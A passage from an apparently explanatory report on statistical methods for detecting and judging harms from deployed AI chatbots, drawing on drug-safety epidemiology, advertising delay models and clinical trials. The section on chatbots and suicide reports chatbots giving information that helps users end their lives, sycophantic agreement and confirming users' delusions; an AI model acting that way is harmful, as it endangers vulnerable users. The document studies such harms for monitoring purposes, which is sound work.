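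*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method that uses an e-process within a single task. After each step, an automatic verifier scores how likely the model is to succeed. The method divides the probability of the scores so far in failed tasks by their probability in successful ones, and raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 1/α, where α limits the probability of a false alarm in each task. If the assistant's developer adapted the method to detect harmful conversations and set α at 5%, up to 50,000 of a million harmless conversations could cause false alarms. Limiting false alarms to 1,000 would require an α of 0.1%, so the ratio would have to reach 1,000 to raise an alarm. The probabilities of the scores also have to be estimated from past tasks, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

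### Testing who is over-represented among reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting-based test to check whether a system harms some groups more than others. The test needs only the reports and each group's share of users. If a group makes up 10% of users but sends 30% of the reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 3. The test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that this factor exceeds a chosen level β.

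Over-representation could mean that a group suffers more harm or that it reports more readily. Let the reporting ratio be a group's number of reports divided by its number of true harms. Then

over-representation = relative risk × (group's reporting ratio / average reporting ratio),

where the relative risk compares the group's rate of harm with the average for all users. If the group's reporting ratio is at most b times the average, the relative risk must be at least β/b. For example, if the test shows over-representation of at least 1.75 and the developer allows for a reporting ratio 25% above average, the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4.

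The result depends heavily on b. In the earlier assistant example, health professionals had half the conversations but sent 80% of the reports, so they were over-represented by a factor of 1.6. They reported twice as readily as the average user, so the correct bound is 1.6/2 = 0.8, which is their true relative risk. A developer who allowed for only 25% more reporting would get a bound of 1.28 and wrongly conclude that professionals were at higher risk. The developer cannot tell from the reports alone which value of b is right.

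#### How the bets work

For each group, the test starts with one dollar. When a report arrives, it multiplies the money by

1 + λ(x − βm),

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, m is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet. If m is 10%, β is 2 and λ is 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. The bet breaks even if exactly 20% of reports come from the group. The algorithm adjusts λ after each report to make the money grow as fast as possible if the group is over-represented.

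With many groups, Dai and colleagues divide α by the number of groups, a standard method called the Bonferroni correction. They also tried two tests based on how far a group's share of reports differs from βm. One has an exact guarantee, and the other uses an approximation that is faster but less reliable when there are few reports.

#### Myocarditis reports

Dai and colleagues ran the tests on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the US reporting system received them. They defined 29 groups by age and sex and set α at 10%. Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. With β at 2, its lowest value, the approximate test flagged them after 34 reports, the betting test after 61 and the exact test after 69. These alarms would have come between 22 February and 28 March 2021. With β at 3, the tests needed 70 to 111 reports. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, mostly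 in May, when vaccination opened to those aged 12 to 15.

The choice of myocarditis depended on hindsight. Dai and colleagues suggest that early case reports could have prompted a search for it, but a regulator in February 2021 would have had many other harms to consider. With 29 groups and an α of 10%, the betting test raises an alarm at 290 dollars. If it also covered 1,000 possible harms, the threshold would be 290,000 dollars. Because the money grows by multiplication, reaching that threshold would take only about 2.2 times as many reports, or roughly 135 instead of 61, if the evidence accumulated at a steady rate.

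#### Mortgage refusals

The second experiment used 2019 US mortgage applications to three large lenders. The harm was refusing a loan to an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reporting system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one for 115 groups defined by sex, race and age. They tried three patterns of reporting among refused applicants and repeated each test with 100 random orders of reports. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, followed by the average relative risk of the group it flagged.

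| β | Healthier finances, more reporting | Everyone reports | Healthier finances, less reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 reports; 1.70 | 519 reports; 1.65 | 403 reports; 1.65 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 reports; 1.77 | 1,073 reports; 1.72 | 718 reports; 1.68 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 reports; 1.82 | 2,714 reports; 1.75 | 1,688 reports; 1.71 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 reports; 1.98 | 9,977 reports; 1.89 | 4,629 reports; 1.76 |

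The flagged groups had a higher risk, even when most reports came from people whose refusals did not count as harm. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker, because one group's reporting ratio in the third pattern was 2.7 times the average, so a β of 1.2 would guarantee a relative risk of only 0.44. The good results therefore depended on how harm and reporting happened to vary in these data.

The approximate test was faster but worse at identifying high-risk groups. At a β of 1.6 in the third pattern, it stopped after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The exact test was much slower than the betting test and, at a β of 1.8 in the first pattern, never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports.

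The test requires each group's share of users, which a chatbot developer may not know. The test also compares users only with one another, so it would miss a harm that affected every group equally.

### Speed, false alarms and the number of harms

A developer who monitors 1,000 kinds of harm separately, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect up to 50 false alarms even if the system is no worse than before. Dividing the 5% among the harms prevents this but delays real alarms. The table shows the approximate delay for a betting test when the reporting rate for one harm has doubled from the assistant's usual 25 reports per million conversations and the gambler bets on a doubling.

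| Harms monitored | Money needed for an alarm | Expected reports before an alarm | Conversations before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 7.8 | 310,000 |
| 10 | $200 | 13.7 | 550,000 |
| 100 | $2,000 | 19.7 | 790,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 25.6 | 1,030,000 |

The delay grows slowly with the number of harms monitored because the logarithm of the money increases by about 0.39 for each expected report. An alarm takes only 3.3 times as long with 1,000 harms as with one. The size of the increase in the rate affects the delay more. If the rate had quadrupled and the gambler bet on that, an alarm for one of 1,000 harms would take about 160,000 conversations, half as many as detecting a doubling when only one harm is monitored.

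The developer can divide the 5% unequally. Giving half of it to ten especially serious harms and the other half to the remaining 990 would set the threshold at 400 dollars for each serious harm and 39,600 dollars for each of the others. If a serious harm became twice as common, the alarm would then come after about 620,000 conversations instead of 1,030,000. Detecting the same change in one of the other harms would take only about 70,000 more conversations than before.

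Matheny and colleagues argue that a monitoring system should be oversensitive, like a medical screening test, as long as staff have time to investigate the alarms. Even a perfect correction for repeated testing would leave some false alarms caused by biased data. Rare harms remain slow to detect under any of these rules. If a harm usually produces one report per million conversations instead of 25, detecting a doubling of that rate takes 25 times as many conversations, or almost eight million even if the developer monitors only that harm.

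## Judging whether the system caused the harm

An alarm means that a harm has become more common than expected, or that people report it more often. The system may not be the cause. Some users of any popular product will, for unrelated reasons, fall ill, have an accident or die shortly after using it. Investigators therefore have to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the system.

### Observed and expected cases

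The simplest estimate uses the background rate, which is how often the harm occurs without the system. The expected number of cases is

E = number of users × length of the risk period × background rate.

Suppose one million people ask the assistant about a medicine dose, and investigators count hospital admissions for overdose in the seven days after each conversation. If the background rate is 50 admissions per 100,000 people a year, then

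E = 1,000,000 × (7/365) × (50/100,000) ≈ 9.6.

If hospital records show 24 admissions, the ratio of observed to expected cases, R, is 2.5, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 3.7. The excess is about 14 admissions, or (R − 1)/R = 60% of the total. The calculation doesn't show which of the 24 patients belong to that 60%.

The ratio depends on the risk period. If the assistant's advice causes harm only within a week but investigators count admissions over four weeks, they would expect 38 admissions and observe about 53, and the ratio would fall to 1.4.

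The background rate also has to come from people similar to the system's users. People who ask about doses probably take more medicines than average. If their usual rate is 125 admissions per 100,000 a year, the expected number is 24 and there is no excess.

The observed count must be complete too, which rules out the method for most public data on chatbots. Incident records include a death only if someone suspected a chatbot and publicised the case. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts three individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in incident records for 2025, after removing duplicates and composite stories. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 900 million. If these users died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, roughly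 the worldwide average, about 90,000 would die in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Dividing 3 by 90,000 would wrongly suggest that chatbots prevent almost every suicide.

### Comparing a person's exposed and unexposed periods

A self-controlled case series avoids the need for a similar group of people. It includes only people who suffered the harm, and compares how often it occurred during their exposed and unexposed time. Suppose a person's usual rate of harm is λ and exposure multiplies it by R. The expected number of events is Rλt₁ in t₁ exposed days and λt₀ in t₀ unexposed days. Dividing the exposed rate by the unexposed rate gives

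(Rλt₁/t₁) / (λt₀/t₀) = R.

The person's own rate λ cancels, so lasting differences between people, such as sex, genes or a chronic illness, cannot distort the result.

Schuemie and colleagues used this design for the 2009 swine flu vaccine. They compared the 28 days after vaccination with the rest of a nine-month period, leaving out the 30 days before vaccination because people who are ill tend to postpone vaccination. That leaves 215 unexposed days. If 40 people had a certain illness, 10 in the 28 exposed days and 30 in the 215 unexposed days, the estimated ratio would be (10/28)/(30/215), or 2.6.

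Factors that change over time can still mislead. A person who loses a job on Monday, confides in a chatbot on Tuesday and attempts suicide on Wednesday would count as evidence against the chatbot. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) add in *Negative controls and how to use them* that neither the exposure nor the outcome should be chronic. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has no unexposed days for comparison. Death is also a problem because it ends the observation, leaving no unexposed time afterwards.

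### Comparing similar users

When people use a product continuously, investigators can compare them with similar people who don't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) describes such a study of 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about their own Replika, a companion chatbot. From each person's earlier posts, the researchers calculated a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone with that history would be a Replika user. They compared people with similar scores in three other groups, who had posted in forums about general chatbots, in forums about voice assistants, or not about AI at all. For each outcome they then calculated a difference in differences:

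(Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before).

The study compared Replika users' posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. Posts that a text classifier identified as expressing suicidal thoughts increased more among these users than in any of the three comparison groups.

The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups and any change that affects both equally. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika. The researchers checked the trends for the period before people joined the forum, but nobody can check what would have happened afterwards without Replika. The assumption would fail if, for example, people whose partners had died started using Replika and also wrote more about suicide because of their grief. This is a serious possibility because grief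 is a common reason for trying a companion chatbot. People may also start using Replika long before their first forum post, so the earlier period may already include some use.

### Staggered releases and randomised withholding

A company can create a better comparison by releasing a feature to different groups at different times. Suppose region A gets a memory feature in March and region B gets it in June. Between February and April, conversations about a personal crisis rise from 150 to 180 per 100,000 users in A and from 140 to 155 in B. B's increase of 15 is an estimate of how much A's rate would have risen without the feature, so the feature's estimated effect is 15 per 100,000 users instead of A's full increase of 30.

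Comparing two regions that get a feature three months apart assumes that no other change affected only one of them. The comparison also misses any harm that takes more than three months to appear, because by then both regions have the feature. If the company randomly chooses the order among many regions, the early ones are less likely to be places where harm would have risen anyway.

A staggered release could have helped explain some of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Of the 86 reports that said when the harm began, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users. The number of users may also have been growing. Because these changes happened at about the same time, the dates can't show which one mattered.

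Randomised withholding goes further by choosing at random who goes without the product or feature. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported more in-person contact. The study found no significant effect on emotional state. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment, although only 442 participants answered the follow-up survey.

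Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which may have influenced their answers. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most dependent on it may not have taken part. The experiment measured the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started. For example, if dependent users became distressed when they lost access, the chatbot would appear to have been protecting them.

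A randomised experiment can lack the comparison needed to judge whether a system caused a change. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which loneliness fell slightly overall. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbots caused the fall or whether it was due to something else, such as holidays or the season.

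### Measuring bias with negative controls

Without randomisation, some bias usually remains, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Investigators can measure it with negative controls, which are exposures or outcomes known to have no causal link to the one under study. Any consistent effect for a negative control must come from bias. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) compared treatments for depression and included ingrown nails among its 52 negative controls. No treatment for depression causes ingrown nails, but if doctors prescribe a drug mainly to elderly people, who get them more often, a poor analysis will find a link.

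Empirical calibration uses many such controls to correct the real result:

1. Choose 50 to 100 outcomes that the product cannot cause.
2. Run the same analysis on each of them, and record the logarithm of the estimated ratio and its standard error.
3. Fit a normal distribution to these false effects, after allowing for the random error in each. Its mean μ is the average bias, and its standard deviation σ shows how much the bias varies.
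4. Compare the real result with this distribution instead of with zero.

If β is the logarithm of the real ratio and s its standard error, an ordinary test uses β/s. The calibrated test uses

(β − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

Suppose the real ratio is 1.8, so β is 0.59, and s is 0.2. The ordinary statistic is 2.9, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002. If the controls give a μ of 0.2 and a σ of 0.3, the calibrated statistic is only 1.1 and the p-value is 0.14, which means about one analysis in seven would produce a ratio this high without any causal link. Even unlimited data, which would reduce s to zero, would only lower the p-value to 0.10, so the investigators would need a less biased design.

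#### Calibration with the sequential test

Schuemie and colleagues combined calibration with the maximised sequential test in their swine flu study. They added a random bias, drawn from the distribution fitted to the negative controls, to each of the simulated histories that set the alarm threshold, and they recalculated the threshold every month. They then tested 93 outcomes over nine months. The vaccine could not cause any of these outcomes, which included a bruised toe, so every alarm was false. The table shows the share of outcomes that raised an alarm under the self-controlled design and under a comparison with the previous year's rates.

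| Correction | Previous year's rates | Self-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Sequential test only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

When the comparison used the previous year's rates, calibration prevented more false alarms than the sequential test did, and only using both brought the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%. The self-controlled design had little bias to correct, and the differences between its percentages amount to only one to three outcomes. The 93 outcomes included no real harms, so they can't be used to measure how many real harms calibration would hide. In the researchers' simulations, calibration often caused the test to miss more real harms when bias was present.

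#### When the controls have a different bias

Calibration assumes that the controls share the bias of the real comparison, and the main objection is that they may not. Schuemie and colleagues call this assumption a leap of faith, though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. Bots and colleagues say that nobody can verify it. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the controls should share the bias of interest.

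Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, examined the problem with simulated data on 50,000 people. A hidden factor influenced both who received a treatment and who had the outcome. They ran the simulation 500 times with five negative controls and counted how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

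| Effect of the hidden factor on the controls | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on the real outcome | 31% | 79% |
| Varies between controls | 31% | 91% |
| None | 31% | 36% |

Calibration helped greatly when the hidden factor also affected the controls, but hardly at all otherwise. Where it helped, it also made the intervals four to five times as wide. Using 30 controls instead of five improved coverage by only a few percentage points.

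In a study of chatbots and suicide, the main worry is that a personal crisis leads people both to confide in a chatbot and to attempt suicide. Ingrown nails would be a poor control because a crisis doesn't cause them. Late-night use of a music app might be a better control exposure, since sleepless and distressed people may use the app more, but it is unlikely to cause suicide. If suicide attempts followed late-night use of the music app as often as late-night use of the chatbot, distress would be the more likely explanation for both.

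### Assessing a single case

Doctors and regulators also have to judge individual cases. In drug safety they often use the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions on topics such as timing and other possible causes. A score of 9 or more means the drug is considered a "definite" cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 a "probable" cause and 1 to 4 a "possible" one.

*Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* reports a typical case, in which depression began after a dose increase, improved when the patient stopped taking the drug, and returned when treatment resumed. The case scored 7 points. But the drug's level takes about a week to fall by half, so about a quarter would have remained after the two-week break. The doctors therefore treated the return of the depression as supporting evidence rather than confirmation.

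Some of the questions are easier to answer for an AI conversation than for a drug, while others lose much of their meaning.

| Question | For an AI conversation |
|---|---|
| Did the harm begin after exposure? | Logs give exact times, but the user's distress may have begun before the first message |
| Did it improve after stopping? | Possible to observe, but treatment or family support often starts at the same time |
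| Did it return after restarting? | Deliberately testing this could endanger the user |
| Could something else have caused it? | Illness, drugs, bereavement and other crises are all possible |
| Was it worse at higher doses? | Heavy use may be a result of distress as well as a cause |
| Is there objective evidence of exposure? | A full transcript shows exactly what the system wrote |

Rerunning the conversation shows whether a dangerous reply was a freak result, but not whether it changed what the user did.

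Timing is less informative when harm develops gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. Other causes can also contribute. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause.

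Experts don't always reach the same verdict on the same case. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* reports that experts using the World Health Organization's causality categories had an agreement score of 0.76 across 337 drug assessments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts had first agreed on how to interpret the criteria. No such established criteria exist for conversations with a chatbot.

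### Chatbots and suicide

#### What OpenAI's estimate measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that this came to about 1.2 million people.

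The estimate measures how common such conversations are, but not how ChatGPT affected the people in them. It could be the same whether ChatGPT had made 100,000 of these people suicidal, helped 100,000 others recover, or had no effect. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems often struggle to get timely support, and that people increasingly turn to chatbots when distressed. A chatbot that gave better support might attract more of them, which would raise the percentage.

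The percentage is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change it substantially, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false flags would account for about two thirds of the 0.15%.

OpenAI also estimated that a model update had reduced undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The company judged the replies by its own standards and gave no figures on whether fewer users came to harm.

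#### The lawsuits and OpenAI's answer

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that she blames the chatbot's design. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

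OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes produced content that the company's filters should have blocked, usually because the filters rated it as less serious than it was. The company said it was making its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. It has also argued that because mental distress exists in every society, a growing user base will inevitably include people in distress.

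A failed safeguard shows that ChatGPT can give a dangerous reply, but not that the reply caused a particular death. Some users would die by suicide without using a chatbot, but this doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause in any individual case. An earlier illness doesn't rule it out either, because a person with bipolar disorder may be more vulnerable to a chatbot that confirms delusions. A court has to decide whether the product contributed to one person's harm, and even a reliable estimate of the average effect wouldn't answer that. If chatbots prevented as many suicides as they caused, the overall suicide rate would be unchanged, but some families would still have a valid claim.

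#### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 can establish

There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously to suicidal users. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews several tests. In one, which covered 9,000 responses, commercial chatbots provided information that could help someone end their life. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 13.0% of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts. The tests show only what chatbots write, and the survey relies on how the adolescents interpreted what they read.

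In collected cases, families and clinicians suspect chatbots of contributing to harm. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports submitted to a support group. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. They call the results preliminary signal detection, not evidence of cause. A review of press coverage, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed.

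Danish researchers searched psychiatric records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, most commonly through delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. This search doesn't depend on anyone submitting a report, but PsyPost's *AI and mental health* points out that Danish doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, and that the patients might have become worse anyway. The true number could therefore be much higher or lower than 38.

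Only the Replika study and Zhao and colleagues' experiment compared users with people who did not use the product or stopped using it. The Replika study found more suicidal language among users but could not rule out that a crisis came before they began using it. The experiment can support a causal claim, but only about loneliness and social contact over a few weeks. It was too small and short to measure an effect on suicide deaths, since only about 0.002 suicides would be expected among 625 people in two weeks at the average rate.

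A randomised study of suicide would need to follow about 230,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from 10 to 20 per 100,000. Researchers could instead measure suicidal thoughts, which are more common, but a change in thoughts may not predict a change in deaths. OpenAI has enough users to study deaths directly if it randomised the release of a new feature and linked its records to death registers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) calls on companies to share anonymised data on harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. A small effect would still be hard to detect, even with access to company data. A 10% increase in the suicide rate would mean about 9,000 more deaths a year among 900 million users, but detecting it would require about 16 million people in each group.

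## Allowing for harms that appear late

Even a good comparison between users and non-users will miss a harm that hasn't appeared yet. Some harms take months to develop, and people may take months more to report them. After six months of relying on an assistant for everything, a programmer might no longer be able to work without it, and might take another two months to tell the company that makes it.

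Reports lag behind harms, so some harms that have already happened have not been reported yet. Harms also lag behind use, so past use will still harm people who are well today. Epidemiologists combine the same two delays for infections. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) assumes a median of 5.1 days from infection to symptoms, followed by a reporting delay with a median of 3 days in Qatar and between 5 and 6 in Tokyo. A health department that corrected only for slow reporting would know how many people had become ill, but not how many infected people were about to fall ill.

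### Why recent weeks look safer than they are

Suppose the assistant in the running example holds 1.2 million conversations a week, and users eventually send 30 reports about each week's harms. Of these reports, 40% arrive within 30 days of the harm, 70% within 60 days, 90% within 90 days and all of them within 120 days.

| When the harms happened | Reports so far | Reports in the end |
|---|---|---|
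| 120 days ago | 30 | 30 |
| 90 days ago | 27 | 30 |
| 60 days ago | 21 | 30 |
| 30 days ago | 12 | 30 |

A chart of reports by date of harm would show a 60% fall in three months, although nothing has changed. Nowcasting corrects this by dividing the reports so far by the share that should have arrived:

estimated total = reports so far / share expected by now = 12 / 0.4 = 30.

The result estimates total reports rather than total violations, because the correction can't recover harms that nobody ever reports. It is also imprecise, since with 12 reports the 95% interval for the expected total runs from about 16 to 52. If only 5% of reports arrived in the first week, a single report in that week would count as 20.

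The analyst has to estimate the delays from harms old enough that all their reports have arrived. Any report received so far about a harm from 30 days ago took at most 30 days to arrive, so an analyst who used only those reports would conclude that all reports arrive within a month and leave the count at 12.

Statisticians call an observation censored if they know only that the event hasn't happened so far. Suppose 500 people started using the assistant six months ago and another 500 started three months ago. If a tenth of users become dependent in their fifth month, 50 cases will have appeared. Dividing by all 1,000 users gives 5%, half the true figure, because the newer users have not reached their fifth month. Survival analysis avoids this error by counting each person only for the months they were observed.

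Sequential tests need the same correction. In the earlier example, the developer expected 2 reports from 80,000 conversations. If those conversations took place 30 days ago and any harm was immediate, only 0.8 reports should have arrived by now. Five reports would then give a log-likelihood ratio of 4.96, above the alarm threshold of 3.63. Without the correction, the ratio would be 1.58 and the developer would keep waiting.

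### When publicity speeds up reporting

Nowcasting assumes that reports arrive as quickly as they used to. If a newspaper story prompts people to report at once, 80% instead of 40% of reports might arrive within 30 days. The developer would then have 24 reports and estimate a total of 60, twice the true number.

| What changed | Reports after 30 days | Nowcast | Reports after 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
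| Nothing | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| People report sooner | 24 | 60 | 30 |
| More people report | 24 | 60 | 60 |
| Harm doubles | 24 | 60 | 60 |

After 120 days the developer can tell whether people were only reporting sooner, but still can't distinguish more reporting from more harm. The developer can check this sooner by looking for an increase in reports of harms from before the new version's release, which a story would cause but a dangerous new version would not.

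Delays can also differ between kinds of event. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) compared weekly copies of a political violence database over almost a year and found that the delays were systematic. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) lets the probability of each delay depend on the characteristics of the place and period. A developer could include news coverage among those characteristics, but would need data from several earlier stories to learn how it affects delays.

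### Training on outcomes that have not arrived

Late outcomes also distort training labels. If a developer labels every conversation without a reported harm as safe, recent conversations will look safer than old ones. Suppose two kinds of conversation each eventually lead to a report 10% of the time, but one kind is mostly 90 days old and the other mostly 30 days old. A model trained on these labels would estimate risks of 9% and 4%.

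Advertisers have the same problem because a customer may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced the standard solution, which is to model the outcome and its delay together. Let p be the probability that a conversation eventually leads to a reported harm, and F(a) the share of such reports that arrive by age a. Then

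P(report after delay d) = p f(d),

P(no report by age a) = 1 − pF(a),

where f(d) is the probability density of a delay of d. Training looks for the p and F that make the observed data most probable. For a conversation without a report so far, the probability that one is still to come is

p(1 − F(a)) / (1 − pF(a)).

If p is 10%, this is 6.3% after 30 days and 1.1% after 90 days. So the model treats an old conversation without a report as nearly safe and a recent one as largely unknown. It works like positive-unlabelled learning with a reporting rate that rises as the conversation ages.

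Recent conversations alone can't separate the two parts of the model. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, express the difficulty as

rate seen early = final rate × share that arrives early.

If 0.4% of conversations lead to a report within 30 days, the final rate could be 1% with 40% of reports arriving early, or 4% with 10% arriving early. One advertising method estimates the delays from newly arrived purchases, including those that follow old clicks, and corrects for changes in the number of clicks. Without that correction, growth would make delays seem shorter. Suppose half of all reports about an assistant arrive in the first month after a conversation and half in the second, and use of the assistant doubled a month ago. Two thirds of the reports arriving now would then come within a month of the conversation, because recent conversations outnumber older ones. In a test on the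 advertising system of the video app Kwai, the method increased purchases and other target actions by about 2%.

Advertising delays are short, though. In a public dataset described in *MTL-MHOL* (2026), most purchases came within a day and the longest delay was 12 days. A developer with only three months of records can't learn from them how often harm appears after six months.

#### Late costs in reinforcement learning

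A harm that appears late has the same effect on training as a detector with low sensitivity. A system retrained monthly may learn to prefer the more dangerous of two behaviours if most of that behaviour's harms take more than a month to appear.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes a limit on cumulative cost as a natural way to handle late costs, because a cost counts towards the total whenever it arrives. But the paper deals with lags in communication and machinery, and a cost that arrives after training has ended has no effect on what was learned.

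Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Prudent-Banker*, study a learner that has a trusted baseline policy, such as a standard medical treatment, and sees the loss from each action only later, so it may repeat a harmful action many times before the first bad result arrives. They call these unseen losses a "hidden debt". Their algorithm at first mostly follows the baseline and uses its own learned policy with a small probability. It raises that probability only when the losses seen so far favour the learned policy by more than a threshold, which includes a margin for unseen losses.

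The margin covers the worst values that the missing losses could take, so its size depends on how many can be missing at once. If m losses are missing at the same moment, their delays must be at least 1, 2, …, m rounds, so the total delay D over all rounds is at least m(m + 1)/2. If D is 10,000, for example, no more than 140 losses can be missing at once. Hu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of D. However, the baseline must give every possible action some chance of being chosen, which is unacceptable if some actions are never safe. If the baseline causes late harm, the algorithm may do so too.

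### Using an early outcome in place of a late one

Developers who can't wait six months for a label may use a surrogate outcome, which is an early outcome that stands in for a late one. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful example at Spotify. The company wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to for 60 days, but a new podcast has no 60-day record. The model learns from older podcasts how early listening relates to the 60-day result, then updates its prediction for a new podcast every day. In a large randomised test, it gave better recommendations than a system without the early data. Because the first week of listening is part of the 60-day total, this prediction is easier than most, including predicting a later injury from a user's first week with a chatbot.

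DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, give two conditions for a valid surrogate in medicine:

- The surrogate and the late outcome are strongly correlated.
- The treatment's effect on the surrogate fully captures its net effect on the late outcome.

The second condition often fails because a treatment can affect the late outcome by other routes.

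#### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Hundreds of thousands of patients a year took drugs that suppressed these heartbeats before anyone had tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a pilot study with 500 patients tested four drugs against placebo but was too small to show an effect on deaths. At the later trial's death rates, groups of 100 patients would have had about 3 deaths on placebo and 8 on a harmful drug, a difference that chance could explain.

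The main trial first gave patients one of three drugs to see whether it worked on their heartbeats. By March 1989, the drug had worked in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%. The researchers then randomly assigned only those patients to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months.

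| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

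The third drug, moricizine, continued in a second trial with patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the researchers also stopped this trial early, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit had become unlikely. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia, a difference that could be due to chance.

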